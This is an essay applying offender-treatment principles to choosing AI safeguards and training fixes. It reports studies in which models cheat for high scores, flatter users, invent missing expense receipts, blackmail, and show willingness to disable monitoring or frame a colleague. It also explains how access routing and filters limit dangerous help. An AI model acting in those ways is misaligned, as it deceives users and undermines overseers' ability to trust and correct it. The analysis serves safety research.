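An insurer that finds its model writing more bad letters still has to decide what to do. The three principles of offender treatment split this decision into three parts. Under the risk principle, the worst a model could do determines how much protection it needs. Under the need principle, a developer chooses a training fix only after finding a cause it can change. Under the responsivity principle, the developer checks that the fix suits the particular model and fault.

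### Capability and the amount of protection

Anthropic offers one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so Anthropic can offer it to everyone. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Because the underlying model is the same, the difference in safeguards depends on who is using it and how much Anthropic knows about them, not on the model's knowledge or tendencies.

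Anthropic began routing some requests to a weaker model in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, which lacked the reasoning ability to complete the dangerous ones. A user who talked Opus 4.8 into cooperating would still get little help, so the safeguard doesn't rely on the model refusing. The safeguard is most likely to fail earlier, when software has to recognize which requests are dangerous.

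To decide how much protection a model needs, a developer should test it with as few safeguards as possible, because a test of the protected version measures the model and its safeguards together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 takes this approach, reporting the overall risk of Mythos, the less restricted configuration. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon and, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic therefore gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

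The risk principle is also a reason not to intervene too much. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic still barred work that has both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

Cutting the number of requests a filter blocks by 85% need not make the model more dangerous. In a hypothetical set of a million biology requests, 100 are dangerous. A filter catches 95 of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest, or about 20,000 harmless requests. The developer could make the 85% cut by unblocking only harmless requests, and the filter would still catch the same 95. To check that it did, the developer would need to test the filter on requests already known to be dangerous. The amount of protection therefore depends on two evaluations,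 one of the model's capabilities and one of the safeguard's errors.

### A single yardstick for capability

A developer or regulator might prefer to set the amount of protection by one general measure of progress instead of a separate test for each danger. One candidate is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position i. The exponent is the loss, which pretraining reduces. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to 0.5 lowers the perplexity to 2.

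A limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer that had reached the limit could keep adding abilities that perplexity doesn't measure. Perplexity is also an average over a large amount of text, and dangerous material is a tiny part of that text. A developer that filtered weapons information out of its training data might make its model much less useful to an attacker while hardly changing the average.

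A lab could still use perplexity to decide when to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities. It can't use perplexity to choose safeguards, because a low perplexity doesn't show whether the danger lies in biology, hacking or something else.

### Findings that can choose a training fix

A capability test shows how much harm is possible, but neither it nor a rate of misbehavior shows a developer which examples to train on. Suppose an agent that files expense claims invents a missing receipt in 12% of 500 test tasks. That rate could result from broken receipt-search software, or from fine-tuning data that includes claims in which an employee had filled the gaps with guesses.

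To find out, the developer changes one thing at a time and runs another 500 tasks. With the search repaired, the agent invents receipts in 3% of tasks. With the search still broken, a copy of the model trained without the doubtful claims invents them in 11%, and the difference from 12% could easily be chance. The broken search is therefore the main cause, and the operator can repair it without retraining the model. The developer may still want to train the agent to report a failed search, because the search will break again someday, but removing the doubtful claims would not achieve this.

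The need principle asks for this kind of evidence. The table applies it to four places where a developer or operator can intervene.

| Finding | Mitigation | Evidence required first |
|---|---|---|
| With few safeguards, the model can help with something dangerous | Access limits: block or reroute requests, admit only vetted users | A capability test of the least restricted version, and a test of how often the limits fail |
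| The dangerous ability depends on a recognizable body of text | Base-model data: filter that text out of the next model | Small matched models with and without the text, tested for dangerous and useful abilities |
| A bad tendency comes from pretraining and returns after fine-tuning | Base-model data: add better examples, first in midtraining | Matched models compared after post-training as well as before |
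| The model misbehaves in many settings, and changing its examples changes the rate | Fine-tuning | A matched copy without the new examples, new test questions, and tests for other faults |
| The model misbehaves when a rule is unclear or the permitted method fails | Operating instructions, or repairs to tools | The same tasks with and without the change |
| Serious misbehavior has no known cause | Access limits and monitoring until someone finds the cause | Confirmation that the failure is real |

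Access limits reduce harm whatever caused the behavior, so developers can impose them without knowing the cause. When the possible harm is severe, developers should limit access first and investigate afterward. These limits also make the model less useful, as Fable 5's false alarms show.

Changes to base-model data need the strongest evidence. They cost the most, and comparing base models can lead to the wrong conclusion, as it did when Tice and colleagues added text about badly behaved AI to the training data.

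Instructions are cheap enough to try without much evidence, but a successful instruction doesn't show that the underlying tendency has gone.

### Treatments that help one fault and worsen another

A developer that has found a changeable cause can still choose a harmful treatment. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested whether consistency training, which Gupta and colleagues studied as a remedy for misleading hints, affects some faults differently from others.

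Researchers applied seven methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They started from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, gave each trained model one of four faults, and repeated the process five times for the smaller models. One fault was cheating to get a high score. Another was sycophancy, which they created by training models to confirm users' correct arithmetic. They then tested whether these models also confirmed wrong answers, such as 8 instead of 6 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18.

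Two of the methods use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with a misleading cue. The first method trains the model to answer the cued prompt as it answered the plain one, and the second trains it to have the same internal activations for both. The remaining five methods have the model choose, filter, revise or score its own answers, then train it on the results.

| Fault | Runs that improved, all methods | Average change, matching answers | Average change, matching activations |
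|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating for a high score | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in the data | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

The changes are in percentage points of misbehavior, so negative numbers are improvements. A developer who had seen only the first two rows would probably have recommended consistency training for sycophancy too, which would have made most of those models worse.

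The likely reason is that these models were already sycophantic on plain prompts. Their own answers served as the training targets, so training reproduced the sycophancy. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with similar methods, but on ordinary models, whose answers to plain prompts were mostly sound. In a related result, Africa and Mani found that consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama and left it almost unchanged in instruction-tuned versions. The effect therefore depends on the model's state before training as well as on the fault being treated.

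Africa and Mani also derive a check that a developer can run before training. Some of the methods generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. For these, the developer checks whether η(s), the chance that an answer with score s is misaligned, rises with s. If it does, keeping the highest-scoring answer increases misalignment, and generating more answers increases it further. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user and the method keeps the highest-scoring of three. If flattering answers always score higher, the method keeps a flattering answer 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time. If they always score lower, it keeps one 12.5% of the time, and if the score is unrelated to flattery, 50%.

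In the experiments, η was mostly flat, so choosing among answers can't explain most of the changes. Training a model on one of its own answers per question, without choosing among several, reduced cheating by 7.1 points and left sycophancy about the same. Africa and Mani infer that a shift in the style and content of the training text caused most of the improvements, and that choosing and scoring answers made sycophancy worse. The second inference fits poorly with a flat η, and they acknowledge that they don't have a complete explanation.

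As a side effect, the training made the models more compliant with harmful requests, which tests of the original fault would have missed. Their average compliance score on a benchmark of such requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. Results also varied with model size. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the training eliminated emergent misalignment but increased cheating. Africa and Mani ran each of those conditions only once, so the reversal is tentative, but it supports their advice to test models after the training and at the size the developer plans to release. They created all four faults artificially, and faults that arise in ordinary training may respond differently.

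### The same data before and after the harm

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four repairs for emergent misalignment, each a set of 2,000 training examples. Two sets contained correct financial or medical advice, and a third contained general knowledge questions. In the fourth, called self-recognition, the model had to pick which of two news summaries it had written.

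The misalignment score was an average over four tests, covering truthfulness, Betley's open-ended questions, willingness to disable monitoring, and willingness to frame a colleague. In GPT-4.1, fine-tuning on unpopular artistic tastes had raised the score to 0.49, compared with 0.03 for the original model. All four repairs lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.08. On a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, correct advice worked best and self-recognition least well.

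The results changed when the researchers gave models the same examples before the harmful training, to test whether they would protect against it. Correct financial or medical advice left the Qwen model more misaligned after training on risky financial advice than no preparation did. Of the four kinds of examples, only self-recognition improved every measure on GPT-4.1, and it never made any model substantially worse. A developer that repairs one model with good advice therefore can't assume that giving the next model that advice before harmful training will protect it.

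The content of the self-recognition training seems to matter. In a control, training on the same format with randomly labeled summaries made the two open models more misaligned. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 models trained this way, so the control has no results for them.

They also found a possible way to predict which models would respond to treatment. They asked each misaligned model "Who are you?" 100 times and counted how many different kinds of answer it gave. GPT-4.1 gave scattered answers after training on unpopular tastes, and treatments based on self-recognition or self-description worked well. After training on insecure code, it still described itself consistently, and those treatments worked less well. This resembles a responsivity assessment, in which staff look for traits that predict how a person will respond to treatment. But the comparison involves one model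 and two kinds of harmful data, and changing the prompt can easily change the result. The insecure-code model's answers also became scattered when the prompt asked for a Python string.

The four tests, like the ones Dubiński and colleagues criticized, don't include prompts that resemble the harmful training data. The scores of 0.05 to 0.08 show that the repairs worked on ordinary questions, but not how much misalignment would return with prompts closer to that data.

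### Instructions that suit one model and not another

Instructions raise the same problem as training. In the four-model study, Fukui ran more than 600 simulations in which ten agents talked for 16 turns. An automated host increased the social pressure by moving from harmless topics to sexual remarks and threats of exclusion. Fukui compared four conditions, in which agents received no ethical instruction, a short list of rules, rules with reasons, or a description of themselves as thoughtful people with good judgment. The comparison used an index meant to capture the gap between agents' private reasoning and their public behavior.

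With Llama in Japanese, short rules widened the gap, and adding reasons narrowed it. None of the other three models showed the full pattern. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, rules with reasons produced the widest gap in both languages, and the self-description produced the narrowest. Each condition had about 15 simulations and the results varied a lot, so these averages are suggestive at best. They still give an operator reason to test an instruction on its own model before using it, even if the instruction worked on another model.

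Fukui concludes that the form of an instruction matters only in models that deliberate a lot. The study's own results contradict this, because Llama in Japanese scored low on deliberation yet showed the clearest effects of any model.

The result may come from how deliberation was measured. The measure counts phrases such as "from her perspective" or "another option", so a model can score well by writing more. In English, Sonnet's agents wrote about 112,000 characters each, and Qwen3's wrote about 45,000. Sonnet scored slightly higher in total, but Qwen3 scored more than twice as high per 1,000 characters. GPT-4o mini scored far below both models, in total and per 1,000 characters. Fukui describes the measures as coarse starting points and recommends replacing them with classifications by a language model, checked against human judgment.

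Clinicians treat formal compliance as a sign of risk, and this warning from the study deserves more attention than its scores. Fukui's patients, for example, learned the right words without changing their conduct. GPT-4o mini reused the wording of its instructions more than the other models did in nearly every condition, while scoring lowest on deliberation. The simulations didn't test the models on later tasks, so they can't show that such compliance predicts misconduct in a model. But they give developers a reason not to count the right vocabulary as evidence that a treatment has worked.

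### Whether results lead to action

A mapping from findings to safeguards helps only if people use it. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic links some results to safeguards more clearly than others.

| What Anthropic reported | What it did in response |
|---|---|
| The model could help make a known chemical or biological weapon | Kept the biological safeguards from Fable 5 |
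| Its hacking abilities were the strongest of any model Anthropic had released | Set Fable 5.1's filters with a wider safety margin, which also blocks some harmless requests |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was "low" instead of "very low" | Named no new safeguard alongside the rating |

The first two rows follow the risk principle, since a capability result leads to a limit on access. Readers can check that reasoning and disagree with it. In the third row, by contrast, Anthropic attributes the higher rating to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. That uncertainty is a good reason to worry more, but it doesn't identify a cause that training could change.

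Anthropic's work on blackmail comes much closer to meeting the need principle, because Kutasov and colleagues tested possible causes as well as fixes. They published about a year after the first report of the failure, which suggests that a system card issued on release day will often be too early to include such an analysis. A card could still list each serious finding with its suspected cause, the planned fix and how that fix will be tested.

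Research on offender assessment shows why such a list is worth having. Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson (2018), in *Do Risk Assessment Tools Help to Manage and Reduce Risk of Violence*, reviewed 73 studies of what happened after professionals began using risk assessment tools. Seventeen examined whether treatment plans or services matched the needs the assessments had identified. In seven of these, staff addressed fewer than half of the needs, and in nine the match was moderate, with staff generally addressing somewhat more than half. Only one study found a good match, and it relied on probation officers' reports of their own work.

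Direct observation gave less favorable results than such reports. In one study in the review, researchers observed 69 meetings between probation officers and clients and saw the officers use the assessment to manage the case only once. *Risk Assessments for Violence and Reoffending* (Viljoen and Vincent, 2020) cites another study in which 40% of young people on probation received no treatment for any of their needs.

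None of the 17 studies included a comparison group without an assessment tool, so they don't show whether the tools improved or worsened the match. Viljoen and colleagues suggest several explanations for the gaps. Staff may have ignored the assessments, or concentrated on a few important needs because they couldn't treat everything at once. Services may not have existed, and some people may not have attended. Non-attendance has no equivalent in training a model, but the other explanations could apply to a company in which one team runs the tests and another chooses the training data. The review found some evidence that assessments influence the people who carry them out more than they influence outside decision-makers who receive the results.

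Training and written guidelines seemed to help. In one multisite project, standard training on the tool was not enough, and risk level began to predict probation officers' decisions only after their offices adopted policies for using it. In a trial on psychiatric wards, nurses received a list of preventive measures for patients who scored above 7 on a checklist, with advice to consult colleagues about those who scored above 10. Aggressive incidents fell, but the trial couldn't separate the effect of the checklist from that of the list of measures. In another study, adding guidelines did not reduce aggression. The review as a whole found too little evidence to conclude that assessment tools reduce violence.

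A developer can decide before a test which result will trigger which action, and who will carry it out. Otherwise, people who agree on a finding may still respond in very different ways. Viljoen and Vincent describe case managers who received the same assessment of an offender with substance problems and made recommendations ranging from Alcoholics Anonymous to 90 days in residential treatment.

### Causes that people stop trying to change

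Sorting causes into fixed and modifiable may encourage developers to neglect those they label fixed. Viljoen and colleagues summarize a similar fear among critics of offender assessment, that staff may confine people labeled high-risk and give up on rehabilitating them. A developer might likewise use a filter to block a dangerous ability and never ask whether the next model needs that ability.

The evidence in this section suggests that neglect depends not only on whether a problem is labeled fixed or changeable. Probation officers left needs untreated that their own tools had classed as changeable. In Anthropic's system card, the findings with the clearest safeguards are the dangerous abilities, which a developer can't easily remove from a finished model.

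The objection still holds for incentives. A filter that works well makes the underlying problem less urgent, and a company may go on tolerating false alarms long after a better solution becomes available. The definition of a fixed property partly helps, because it specifies an actor, a method and a budget. An operator can record that it cannot remove a model's knowledge of toxins, while the developer records that it could filter the relevant text before the next pretraining run. Each entry then needs an interim safeguard and a review date, which would naturally be the start of a new base model.

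### Tests that guide training

A test also becomes less informative once a developer uses it to choose an intervention. Anthropic's training on near-copies of the blackmail tests was an extreme case, but the problem can arise even if the training data contains nothing resembling the test questions.

Suppose a developer tries 20 fixes, none of which has any effect, and measures the change from each with a standard error of 3 percentage points. By chance alone, the best of the 20 will appear to reduce misbehavior by about 5.6 points on average. The developer will then release a fix that doesn't work. If the developer retests that fix on new questions, the apparent improvement should disappear.

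Developers therefore need two sets of tests. They can use the first as often as they like to look for causes and compare fixes. They should use the second, which the people doing the training never see, to decide whether the chosen fix has worked. The second set should also cover other faults, since consistency training reduced cheating in many of the models that became more willing to fulfill harmful requests.

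Capability tests that set access limits should use a version of the model that tries to answer. After a developer trains a model to refuse questions about weapons, the model will score lower on a test of weapons knowledge, whether or not it has lost any. If the developer relaxed its access limits because of that score, anyone who got past the refusals would find the knowledge still there. Anthropic approximated this kind of test by assessing Mythos instead of Fable.

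Keeping a test separate takes ongoing work. When a fix fails on the second set, the developer will want to read the failed answers to find out why. Once the developer uses those answers to design the next fix, the questions belong with the first set, and someone has to write new ones for the second.
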